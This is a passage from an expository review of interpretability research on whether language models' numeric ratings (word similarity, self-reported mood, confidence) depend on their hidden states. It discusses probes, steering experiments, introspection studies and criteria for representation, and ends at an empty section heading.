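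A second experiment avoids most of these problems. GPT-5.1 wrote one literal and one figurative sentence for each of several hundred concrete nouns, for example about a broken *window* and a *window* into a company's plans. Two people checked the sentences, and the researchers kept 500 pairs. They averaged the hidden states for nouns that people had rated 4 or higher, subtracted the average for nouns rated 2 or lower, and combined the results from all layers into one direction, this time without a trained network.

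From the middle layers onwards, a randomly chosen literal use scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen figurative one about 90% of the time. The literal and figurative sentences used the same nouns, so differences between nouns can't explain this result. Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that the direction may still reflect something correlated with concreteness rather than concreteness itself. The models were also prompted with questions about concreteness, so the experiment doesn't show whether they compute it whenever they read a word like *window*.

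#### Similarity without a trained probe

The other study, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), concerns similarity, which the invented study measures. The researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 a list of definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word it defined, as in "Earth's natural satellite ⇒ moon". The list ended with a new definition and an arrow. They took the hidden state at that last arrow, in the next-to-last layer, as the model's vector for the concept.

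They compared these vectors for the word pairs in SimLex-999, whose human ratings distinguish similarity from association. With 72 examples in the prompt, the similarities between vectors correlated with the human ratings at 0.776. The correlation was 0.464 for FastText vectors and 0.513 for a set of vectors for separate word senses. No probe was trained on the human ratings, so the vectors must already have contained the similarity information in a form that a simple comparison can recover.

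The prompts gave Llama a definition, though, while FastText had only the word. Dictionary definitions of *coast* and *shore* are bound to mention land and water, so some of the similarity between the vectors may come from the definitions. Llama also never rated the pairs, so there were no model ratings to compare with people's.

In a further test, the researchers asked the model for ratings but used its hidden states instead of its answers. To place animals on a scale of size, for example, they gave the model the largest and smallest animals as examples and subtracted the vector for *ant* from the vector for *whale*. They then measured how far along this direction each of the other animals lay. Over 52 such scales, including the danger of animals, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.817, and the correlation was weakest for the age of clothing. Two labelled examples provide little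 information about human ratings, so this result is better evidence than a trained probe that the hidden states contain the kind of ordering a rating expresses.

### Why the results differ

Capone and colleagues found almost no link between vectors and ratings, whether the ratings came from people or from the model. The other studies found moderate to strong links. The studies differ in so many ways that we can't be certain why their results differ, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

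The use of the last layers is an obvious possible explanation, given the results of Tikhomirova and Wulff. *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (2024) also found that the later layers of a Spanish model were less useful for predicting people's judgments of how related two uses of a word are. But late layers can't be the whole explanation, because Xu, Zhang and colleagues used the next-to-last layer, and the last layer was the best one for Pythia-410M.

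The Pythia results count against a general rule that the cosine can't distinguish senses of the same word, as in the invented *lamb* example. Rivière and Trott used 504 sentence pairs, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", with human ratings from a dataset that Trott and Bergen (2021) introduced in *RAW-C*. The cosine distance between the two vectors for *lamb* accounted for 15% of the variation in human ratings in the smallest Pythia model and 59.8% in the best one (a correlation of about 0.77). The model with 410 million parameters, far smaller than those of Capone and colleagues, reached 52.4%.

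Crowded vectors also don't fully explain the weak correlations. Capone and colleagues did not subtract the average vector, which could have weakened Gemma's correlations considerably, since its random pairs had a similarity of 0.75. But Mistral's vectors were much less crowded, and its correlations were no better.

Whether the model was reading or copying the text may matter more. In the Pythia study, the word that settled the sense came just before the noun, and the model read each sentence once. Capone and colleagues took their vectors from sentences that the model was copying out, so that it would already have read both sentences in full. This is sensible for a left-to-right model, but a model that is copying can predict the next word from the original, whatever the current word means. In the last layers, the vector for a copied word may therefore contain more information about its place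 in the sentence than about its sense.

The items also differ. Schiekiera and colleagues compared thousands of nouns, from animals to abstract qualities, so broad categories could account for much of the correlation. Two senses of one word are often closer in meaning than nouns from such different categories. Pythia handled fine distinctions, but the test placed each noun in sentences that were identical apart from one word, which removes most differences of topic. In more varied sentences, those differences would affect the cosine without changing how people judge the word's sense.

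Given the Pythia results, it seems more likely that Capone and colleagues took their vectors from the wrong place than that token vectors represent multiple senses poorly, as they suggest. To test this, researchers could run the same 236 pairs through the same models again and record vectors for both the original sentences and the copies in every layer, with and without subtracting the average. They could also collect an expected rating before the model writes any reasons. If the ratings still didn't match the vectors in any layer, the null result would be much harder to attribute to the method.

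### What a probe trained on human ratings can show

If a probe can predict human ratings from a model's hidden states, those states contain enough information to make the prediction, which is useful to know when the model's own answers are poor. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied this idea to grading and called it "Representation-as-a-Judge". They asked small models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) to grade solutions to mathematics and science problems from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic and fluency, and compared these grades with those from probes on the same models' hidden states.

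The probes' F1 scores were more than 20 points higher on most tasks. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100. The probes scored about 50 to 60 on the five grades, and about 80 to 90 when they only had to separate good solutions from bad ones. Most learned from fewer than 100 examples of each grade. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor answers don't necessarily mean that a model lacks the underlying knowledge.

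DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, supplied the grades this study treated as correct, not people. The probes therefore learned partly how DeepSeek-V3 uses a five-point scale, which the small models had no chance to learn because they answered without examples. The study is also about the quality of reasoning, so it provides little evidence about the meaning of words. It does show that a small model's answers can differ greatly from what a simple classifier can read from its hidden states.

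A good probe doesn't explain the model's own rating, however. Take the results for Llama-3.1-8B on nouns in sentences, where the probe correlated with human ratings at 0.88 and the model's number did so at 0.66. If both figures came from the same items, the correlation between the probe and the number could lie anywhere between

(0.88 × 0.66) − √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.66²)) = 0.22

and 0.94, which is the result with a plus sign in place of the minus. At 0.94, the model would be expressing nearly the same information as the probe. At 0.22, the two would agree with people for largely different reasons. A researcher who wants to explain the rating should therefore report this correlation directly, or train the probe to predict the model's ratings instead of people's.

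Even a perfect prediction wouldn't show that the model uses the information. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that their vectors closely matched people's similarity ratings, but they warn that a model doesn't necessarily use such representations when it writes ordinary text.

A weak match between the ratings and the cosines is just as inconclusive. The vectors for *coast* and *shore* could have a low cosine because they come from an unsuitable layer, because the average vector hasn't been subtracted from them, or because the shared meaning takes up only a few of their 4,096 numbers. The model could use those few numbers and ignore the rest, as a probe can. Its rating of 6 would then depend on an internal representation of meaning that the cosine missed.

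## Testing whether the rating depends on an internal state

To learn whether a rating depends on a hidden state, a researcher has to change the hidden state and check whether the rating changes. Predicting the rating from the hidden state isn't enough, because the model may not use the information that makes the prediction possible. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) could predict a model's stated confidence from its hidden states at several points in the prompt, but changing the hidden states at some of those points made no difference to the answer.

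### How an intervention works

The most common intervention is steering. The researcher runs the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as happy and sad replies, and subtracts the average hidden state for one set from the average for the other. The result is a direction, v. While the model processes the rating question, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the hidden states at a chosen layer:

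new hidden state = h + αv

If the average hidden state is (4, 1) for happy replies and (2, 1) for sad ones, the difference v is (2, 0). With α = 0.5, adding αv changes a hidden state of (3, 5) to (4, 5). The remaining layers then run as usual. The text is unchanged, so any change in the rating must come from adding αv.

This proves little by itself, because a large push in any direction can disturb an answer. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length. They also need to test directions for unrelated concepts, as *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows. It steered two models towards one task and scored the effect on a scale where 1 means the model always gave the target answer. In Llama, the task's own direction scored 0.824, while another task's direction scored −0.028 and a random one −0.316. In the other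 model, the task's own direction scored 0.544 but another task's direction scored 0.665, so the effect there did not depend on what the direction represented.

Another check is to subtract a direction instead of adding it, which should have the opposite effect. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steered models along several concept directions and found that some directions shifted the models' choices the same way whether they were added or subtracted. The valence direction, which runs from bad to good, had the clearest opposite effects.

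### Ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity

Martorell and Bianchi used steering to study the self-ratings described earlier. Eight chat-tuned models gave these ratings after each turn of 100 ten-turn conversations, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user. The researchers asked each rating question in a copy of the conversation so that it wouldn't affect later turns.

To build a probe for happiness, the researchers had each model answer 20 neutral questions twice, once told to be happy and once told to be sad, and compared the average hidden states. They built the other three probes the same way. To check the probes, they steered replies in both directions along each one and asked another model which reply sounded happier, more interested and so on. It picked the intended reply 82% of the time in the median case, so steering along the probes does affect how the models write.

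The researchers then compared each rating with two probe scores. The first was the average over the model's last reply before the question, and the second came from the position where the model was about to answer it. With eight models and four states, there were 32 cases.

| | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a significant positive association | 13 | 19 |
| Variance in ratings explained, those cases only | 2.0% | 13.6% |
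| Variance in ratings explained, all 32 cases | 1.0% | 8.4% |

A 2.0% share of variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, and 13.6% to about 0.37. Over the ten turns, the ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the probe scores for the same states fell. The model's ratings therefore gave very little information about its state during the conversation.

#### What the question changed

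Asking the model about happiness also shifted the probe's score, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position in the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the score just as much, so the shift does not show that being asked about happiness changes how happy a model is.

The question also scrambled the order of the scores, which, unlike a uniform shift, could weaken the link between ratings and earlier states. The median correlation between scores from the starts of two consecutive ordinary replies was 0.50, but it was only 0.12 when one of the scores came from the answer to the rating question. Martorell and Bianchi believe the question largely replaced the earlier state. The other possibility is that their probe, which they built from ordinary prose, measures something else when the model is about to print a digit.

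However, the happiness probe predicted the happiness rating much better after the happiness question than after the question about length, and the other three probes followed the same pattern. The request for a digit therefore can't be the only explanation.

#### What steering changed

Steering along a state's own probe shifted the rating significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 cases. In two cases it shifted the rating in the opposite direction, and in five the change was not significant. The average difference in rating between negative and positive steering was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state.

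Martorell and Bianchi tried random directions only in the two smallest Llama models, with 20 directions for each state. If a probe's direction were no better than a random one, it would have the largest effect of the 21 about 5% of the time, and it would have both the largest effect and the right sign about half as often. The probe's direction beat all 20 random ones in four of the eight cases. In the smallest model, random directions moved ratings by up to 3.96 points, so a shift of a point or two in that model means little. The signs are more reassuring, because only two of the 27 significant shifts went the wrong way, while random pushes would be expected to do so about half the time.

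Correlation and steering can give very different results, as they do for Llama 3.2 3B. The first column of numbers gives the association between the rating and the probe after the question, in standard deviations. The other columns give changes in the rating, in points. The results for random directions come from half as many conversations.

| State | Association | Steering throughout | Largest of 20 random directions | Steering only before the question |
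|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| Interest | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 2.75 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Impulsivity | 0.45 | 1.54 | 1.27 | 0.04 |

The happiness probe predicted the happiness rating well, but steering along seven of the random directions changed that rating more than steering along the probe's direction did. The focus probe hardly predicted the focus rating, yet steering along its direction had by far the largest effect. A researcher who relied on the correlations would have misjudged the effects of steering in both cases. The last column also supports the main finding, since altering the state before the question made almost no difference except for focus.

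#### Whether the rating belongs to one state

If a rating of interest measures interest, it should match the interest probe better than the other three probes. Across all the ratings, the matching probe came first in only 9 of 32 cases, when chance alone would give 8. A more sensitive test, which compared the sizes of the associations, showed that ratings matched their own probes better than the others by slightly more than chance would predict. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the happiness probe. The probes' directions were only partly similar, and this similarity explained little of the overlap.

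The model's ratings of its own state weren't specific to itself either. They were related almost as strongly to its ratings of the user's state as to its ratings of "the assistant" in the third person. Larger models distinguished their own state from the user's better, but their ratings didn't become more specific to the matching probe in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Martorell and Bianchi steered each rating only along its own probe and random directions, so they tested specificity by correlation. The correlation was a poor predictor of how steering affected the focus rating, so it would be worth steering each rating along the other three probes as well.

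### A confidence judgment formed before the question

Kumaran and colleagues studied a different rating, a model's confidence that it has answered a question correctly. Their main model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, also one of the eight models in *Don't Ask*. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. In the main prompt the ratings were phrases such as "Almost certain", and they repeated the experiments with numbers.

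At the line break, the model has read the answer but not the request for a rating. If the hidden state there already contains a confidence judgment that the model later uses, the model must have formed it without being asked. The researchers tested for such a judgment in several ways.

| Intervention | What they changed | Effect on the confidence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Pushed the line break's hidden state towards high or low confidence | Rose or fell accordingly |
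| Patching | Replaced the answer's tokens with averages, then restored the original hidden state at the line break | Dropped to the lowest level, then partly recovered |
| Ablation | Replaced the line break's hidden state with an average over 100 trials | Partly disrupted |
| Swap | Copied in the line break's hidden state from another question | Moved towards the other question's confidence |
| Attention blocking | Stopped the final colon from attending to the line break | First token changed in about 21% of trials, against about 10% in a control |

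The swap is the most informative of these experiments. A hidden state from another question also carries information about that question, which could change the rating for reasons unrelated to confidence. To check for this, the researchers also swapped hidden states between questions with the same confidence level, and the ratings shifted much less. Steering, patching and swapping had no such effects at the token right after the line break, so the effects depended on position.

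Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, which is also consistent with a judgment that forms at the line break and then moves to the colon. When the researchers stopped the colon from attending to the question and answer, the ratings changed no more than in the control. They conclude that the model doesn't wait until it is asked to work out its confidence. This may be too strong, because the instruction tokens could still have attended to the answer and passed information to the colon. But the model clearly had a usable judgment before the colon.

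That judgment reflected more than the probabilities of the answer's words. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10.0% of the variance in confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38.0%, or about 75% in another analysis in the paper. Kumaran and colleagues call this stored judgment the dominant source of the rating, but not the only one. That qualification is justified because blocking left most ratings unchanged.

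### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies differ on whether the rating mostly reflects what the model computed before the question or after it. Differences between models can't explain this, because Gemma 3 27B showed both patterns. Its confidence was present before the request, but its ratings of its own state had associations of only −0.06 to 0.16 with the probe scores from its previous reply.

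Differences between the two states could explain the results. Whether an answer is right is a fixed fact about a short piece of text, and a model could use a sense of it even when no one asks, for example to decide whether to correct itself. Keeping track of how interested it is may have no comparable use for the model.

The researchers also examined different token positions. Kumaran and colleagues found confidence at the single position after the answer. Martorell and Bianchi averaged over the whole reply but left out the tokens that mark its end, so their probe would have missed a judgment stored there. Their test of steering before the question makes this less likely, but they ran it only in Llama 3.2 3B.

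The percentages from the two studies can't be compared directly. Kumaran and colleagues trained their probe to predict the confidence ratings, while Martorell and Bianchi built theirs from replies written in different moods and then checked whether it predicted ratings. The second method is bound to give lower percentages.

Emotional information from earlier text can affect a model's later answers, at least when those answers are choices. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* steered models only while they read passages about visits to certain zones, and this shifted which zone they later preferred. Models' stated feelings may be a poorer guide to their choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had models rate how winning or losing money would feel and then choose between gambles and sure amounts. The ratings didn't reliably explain the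 choices better than the amounts of money did.

These findings are compatible because a model can form one judgment in advance and another only on request. Researchers have to find out which applies to each kind of rating. The two main studies cover affect and confidence, so neither shows how a model rates word meanings.

### Introspection

Researchers disagree about whether ratings like these count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a modest standard: a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Google's Gemini's description of how it had written a poem included the false claim that it had read the poem aloud several times. This claim most likely came from the many human accounts of writing in its training data.

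In Comșa and Shanahan's positive example, Gemini ran at a low temperature and inferred from the consistency of its recent replies that its temperature was "relatively low". They count this as minimal introspection because the setting affected the text and the text affected the report. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that any reader could have made the same inference. In its tests, models asked to write a crazy sentence at a low temperature often reported a high temperature, and they estimated their own temperature no more accurately than they estimated other models' temperatures.

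On this stricter view, a model introspects only if it has better access to its own states than an outsider has. The near-twin test found no such advantage for knowledge of grammar. But *Looking Inward*, a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues, found that a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did.

To test for a causal link, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a concept's direction to a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists Lindsey's four criteria for a model's report of its internal state. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state, and this influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also represent that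 it is in that state, not just put the state into words. Lindsey concludes that models can give accurate reports of this kind, but not consistently.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 53.9% of its coherent answers and never did so in 30 trials without an injection. But it named the right concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time.

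Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detected that something was unusual without detecting what it was. They attribute the correct names to the steering itself, because a model steered towards bread tends to talk about bread. Some of the reported detections may also have come from a habit of agreeing. At one setting that worked well for detection, Qwen also reported 29% of the time that it felt it had hands.

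The same explanation could apply to steered ratings. Steering towards happiness may raise a happiness rating by making cheerful answers more likely, even if the model doesn't assess any internal state. Martorell and Bianchi take their steering results as evidence of the causal link that Comșa and Shanahan require. But Comșa and Shanahan also require accuracy, and the ratings hardly matched the model's states before the question was asked.

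Ratings of word pairs avoid much of this dispute. A model that gives *coast* and *shore* a 6 is judging two words rather than reporting on itself, so it doesn't need to represent its own states or have better access to them than an outsider. But a researcher can treat the 6 as evidence about the model's internal state only if that state causes the rating, and does so because of the information about meaning it carries.

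### Interventions on judgments of meaning

Schiekiera and colleagues measured only correlations between word choices and hidden states. They propose altering specific hidden states and checking whether the pattern of choices shifts as predicted. A literature search found no study that had done this for numeric similarity ratings of word pairs, though two studies from 2026 come close.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes, such as one from ugly to beautiful, by averaging the differences between the vectors of ten pairs of opposites. They then asked Llama models which end of an axis they associated more with each of 360 words, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. To steer a word along an axis, they changed the hidden states only where that word appeared, so the change couldn't act directly on the answer.

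Steering a word along one axis also shifted its ratings on others. Suppose the axis from ugly to beautiful has a cosine of 0.4 with the axis from hard to soft. Pushing *piano* 5 units towards beautiful then also moves it 5 × 0.4 = 2 units towards soft. If the model's answer depends on where the word lies along each axis, the model should become somewhat more likely to call *piano* soft. Across pairs of axes, the shifts followed the cosines.

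The study reports no tests with random directions, but this pattern is some evidence against a general disturbance, whose effects would not be expected to follow the cosines. The effects were about ten times weaker in the model with 70 billion parameters than in the one with 3 billion. Kozlowski and Boutyline think the larger model is harder to steer, because even the effects on the steered axis were weaker.

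In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) had six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rate the acceptability of sentences such as "Lions have manes" from −3 to +3. They found directions in the models' internal states for several properties of a sentence, including whether it is true and whether it claims too much. They pushed the models along these directions at the end of the question, before the models had read how to format their answers, which makes it less likely that the researchers were simply pushing towards a digit.

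A standard push towards "true" raised the expected rating by 0.59 to 2.50 points, depending on the model, while a random push changed it by at most 0.11. The direction for claiming too much is an even better control. Pushing along it lowered acceptability in all six models. The models had rated that property on the same scale from −3 to +3, so a direction that only encoded "give a higher number" would have raised acceptability.

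Abassy and colleagues also tested shifts no larger than the natural differences between statements. They moved statements that scored low on a quality such as truth to the position of high-scoring ones along its direction, and vice versa. Swaps along the truth direction still moved ratings by up to 1.8 points in five of the six models. Ordinary steering along the direction for how striking a property is (such as mosquitoes carrying malaria) had raised ratings by 0.22 to 0.51 points, but swaps along it moved them by no more than 0.07. So a model can respond to a large artificial push along a direction that makes almost no difference to its normal ratings.

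### An experiment for *coast* and *shore*

A good test changes part of what *shore* means to the model while leaving the word recognisable. This is better than pushing *shore* towards *lawyer* and checking whether its similarity rating with *coast* falls. A strong enough push could make the model process the word as *lawyer*. The rating would then fall whether or not it depends on the internal state being tested, just as if the researcher had typed a different word.

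1. Build a direction from seaside to inland places out of pairs such as *harbour* and *station* or *beach* and *meadow*, leaving out *coast* and *shore*.
2. Add it to the hidden states at *shore*, in a middle layer, with a push no larger than the natural differences between such words.
3. Record the expected rating of *shore* with *coast*, with *meadow* and with *lawyer*, and do the same for many other seaside words.
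4. Repeat this with at least 20 random directions of the same length, and with directions for unrelated concepts such as pleasantness.
5. Reverse the scale for some pairs, so that a lower similarity requires a higher number.
6. Ask the steered model to spell the word, to check that it still reads *shore*.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| *Shore* becomes less similar to *coast* and more similar to *meadow*, and the control directions do neither | The rating depends on information about what kind of place a shore is, as the representational reading predicts |
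| *Shore* becomes less similar to every word | The push damaged the word's hidden state in general |
| The numbers fall on both the normal and the reversed scale | The push favours low digits |
| Random or unrelated directions work as well | There is no evidence that the meaning of the direction matters |
| The model can no longer spell *shore* | The push replaced the word, so the result can't separate the two readings |
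| The ratings stay the same, but the model continues "They walked along the shore until" differently | The model uses the information when it writes but not when it rates, which favours the proficiency reading |
| Nothing changes | The direction, layer or strength may be wrong |

The last result would be the hardest to interpret, so the experiment needs a case where steering should work. *Represented but misread* (2026) used the direction along which a model's own answers vary. If steering along that direction doesn't change the rating either, the method has failed and the experiment shows nothing about meaning.

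Even when the method works, one direction may capture only a small part of the relevant information. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examined 42 questions about cause and effect that a Qwen model got wrong when it had to answer yes or no. Copying in whole hidden states from questions it had answered correctly had a much larger effect than adding an average direction. If steering doesn't change the rating of *coast* and *shore*, the researcher should also try replacing the whole hidden state at *shore* with the one for a similar word such as *beach*, although this changes the word as well as its meaning.

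A final condition would push both *coast* and *shore* inland by the same amount. If the model compares the two words' hidden states, the pushes should largely cancel and the rating should return towards its original 6.155. If the model relies on a stored fact that the words are synonyms, and still recognises both words, pushing *shore* alone should not have lowered the rating.

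## Deciding what a rating allows one to claim

Few researchers who collect ratings go on to change a model's hidden states, but all of them have to decide what to write about the 6. Many rely on the idea that a prompted rating is a cautious measure. The reasoning behind that idea runs as follows:

1. To rate word pairs well, a model must represent the differences in meaning between them, understand the question, and turn its judgment into a number on the scale.
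2. A failure at any of these steps lowers the model's score.
3. A low score therefore doesn't show that the representation is missing, and the model represents at least as much as its score suggests.

"Score" has to mean how accurate the ratings are over many pairs, such as how often they put two pairs in the right order. A single pair's rating can't be the score, because mistakes can raise a rating as easily as lower it. For example, a model that reversed the scale would give the unrelated words *coast* and *lawyer* a 7.

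Suppose a model represents the relevant difference in 90% of comparisons, interprets the question correctly in 90% of those, and uses the scale properly in 80% of the comparisons where it does both. If it gets all the others wrong, its score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, well below the 90% of comparisons in which it represents the difference.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that failure always shows a missing ability. Failure is still evidence of a missing ability, but it is weaker evidence when models that have the ability often fail for other reasons. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model represents some distinction, and a model that lacks it fails the test 90% of the time. If a model that has it fails only 19% of the time, then a failure lowers the probability that this model has it from 0.5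 to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.90) = 0.17. If a model that has it fails 70% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.44. A low score is therefore stronger evidence of a missing ability in a large chat model than in a small base model, which fails for other reasons more often.

### How ratings can overstate what a model represents

The last part of the argument, that the model represents at least as much as its score suggests, needs an extra assumption. It holds only if the model can't succeed without the representation. Let r be the share of comparisons in which the model represents the difference, s its chance of answering those correctly, and g its chance of answering the others correctly by some other route:

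score = r s + (1 − r) g

With r = 0.2, s = 0.72 and g = 0.8, the score is 0.144 + 0.64 = 0.784, almost four times the share that the model represents. The score understates r only when the model gives fewer right answers without the representation than wrong answers with it. If the researcher scores the order of two pairs, guessing alone makes g about 0.5.

When people take a test, we usually assume that g is small. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this is reasonable because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and consistently. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, so a few good questions can expose the error. The same questions are a valid test for a model only if models misunderstand concepts as people do.

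To find out, the researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed 40% each of the tasks that asked for a new example and the tasks that asked for an edit. They also got about 27% of the classification tasks wrong, reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that they didn't.

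Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but gaps of this kind still appear. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model identified what characters in a story knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but answered only 27.5% of questions correctly when it had to apply that knowledge to the characters' behaviour. The smallest gap for any model on the benchmark was 21.0 percentage points. Part of the gap could be closed, which suggests that the models had information they weren't applying.

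Neither study used similarity ratings, so they show only that a model can state something correctly and fail to use it. A model can also be influenced by a word and deny that the word matters. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) identified words in a prompt whose removal substantially changed the model's response, then asked the model whether those words mattered. Depending on the model and dataset, the model called between 9.1% and 68.0% of them irrelevant. A model's statements about a word are therefore unreliable evidence, in both directions, of how the word affects its processing.

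#### Right answers by another route

A model may also judge words by something other than their meaning. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) tested whether models knew what individual words meant and whether they could disambiguate pairs of words. A model's performance on one task barely predicted its performance on the other. The paper concludes that models relied mainly on spelling when they saw a pair in isolation. The weak relationship between the two tasks makes it unlikely that they relied on meaning, but it doesn't prove that they relied on spelling. Relying on spelling could inflate the rating of *coast* and *coastline*, but would do little to raise that of *coast* and *shore*. A researcher can check for this effect by including words that look alike but differ in meaning, such as *coast* and *roast*.

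A model might also produce a rating by recall. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares recall to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't supply 13 × 12. Testing a model on new items can therefore show whether it is only looking things up. Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which a model saw 60 colour codes with their names and had to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% by chance. Patel and Pavlick then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model couldn't have memorised those pairings, but it still scored 36%.

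One objection is that a model might use an approximate table, which matches a new item to the stored item it most resembles. Such a table could translate "kitty" as *chaton*, the French for "kitten", because the two English words share letters. Yetman replies that matching items by shared features already requires representing those features. That seems right, but it doesn't establish which features the model represents. A model that rates new word pairs well must represent something about the words, but the researcher still has to show that it represents their meaning.

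### Whether right answers have stable support

If two models both rate *coast* and *shore* a 6, one may have a dependable basis for the rating while the other would change it if the question were reworded. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in the hidden states of 16 open models in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*. They used 76,766 queries, made from 4,411 factual and mathematical questions by varying the wording, format, context or language without changing the correct answer.

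For each version, the researchers recorded the hidden state just before the answer and removed any shift that the change of version had caused in all the items. They then measured how far the item had drifted from its original position. The drift, D, is a multiple of the typical distance between two different items of the same kind:

stability = 1 / (1 + D)

An item that drifts as far as the typical distance to a different item has D = 1 and a stability of 0.5.

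For questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in their original form, it also answered 83.8% of the reworded versions correctly when the hidden states were stable, and 66.3% when they were not. Larger models were not always more stable. The Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters had higher average accuracy than the one with 14 billion (0.811 versus 0.784) but lower stability (0.480 versus 0.545).

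So equally correct answers can have different support. But these hidden states come from just before the answer, so, as with Martorell and Bianchi's probe, they may mostly reflect the answer itself. Another result in the same study is consistent with this. The researchers copied the state from the original question into a reworded version that the model had answered wrongly. Copying in the last quarter of the layers recovered the right answer at a rate of 0.87, compared with 0.07 when the state came from a different question of the same kind. About halfway through the network, the rates were 0.38 and 0.36. The information specific to each question appeared at that position only late in the network, when the model was about to answer.

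The researchers also tested whether stability could help predict which answers would fail. They scored the predictions by the chance that a failure gets a higher risk score than a success, so guessing would score 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, predictions based only on the model's outputs scored 0.715, and adding stability and a related measure raised the score to 0.733. Most of the predictive information in the hidden states was therefore already available from the outputs, so a researcher who can only reword the question loses relatively little.

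Shi and colleagues point out that a model's association can be stable and still be false, and that many different hidden states lead to the same token. Their study included no numeric ratings and used plain text without chat formatting. To extend the study to the rating of 6, researchers would have to reword the rating question and track the hidden states at *coast* and *shore*.

### What counts as a representation

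In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a model's hidden states represent a property and gives a test for each.

The hidden states must carry information about the property. They do if a probe can predict the property for items it wasn't trained on.

The model must **use** that information in the task. To test this, a researcher removes the information from the hidden state, changes as little else as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives *is* a probability of 99% and *are* 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using it. If the result is instead 99% for *was* and 1% for *were*, the output has changed but the model still distinguishes singular from plural,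 so the test has not shown that it was using the information.

The hidden state must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, a model might reject "John danced waltzes across the room" because its hidden state encodes *waltzes* as a verb. If so, correcting that encoding should make the model accept the sentence.

This last criterion matters for low ratings because it distinguishes a wrong representation from a missing one. A model might rate *coast* and *shore* at 2 because its hidden states place *shore* among words for supports and props, as in "to shore up a wall". The model has a representation of *shore*, but in the wrong sense, and it may be reporting its judgment accurately. In that case, moving the hidden state towards the seaside sense should raise the rating.

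Yetman accepts the criteria of information and use but rejects the third, misrepresentation. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will get lost every time. Since errors can come from how a system uses a representation, Yetman doesn't think a definition needs to mention misrepresentation. The example also applies to ratings, since a model could represent *coast* and *shore* accurately but make an error when it converts its judgment into a digit.

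A more important disagreement is whether to define representation relative to a single task. Harding does, which suits an experiment. Yetman objects that a representation should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks, just as a map should help explain trips between any two points in a city. By Harding's standard, a successful experiment on ratings would show that the model represents similarity when it rates words. A researcher who wants to say without qualification that the model represents the two words as similar should also show that the same information affects what the model writes, for example when it paraphrases a sentence about a coast. Harding adds that no experiment meets the criteria perfectly, because nobody can hold every other property constant, so support for a claim of representation comes in degrees.

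### Whether the test measures what its name says

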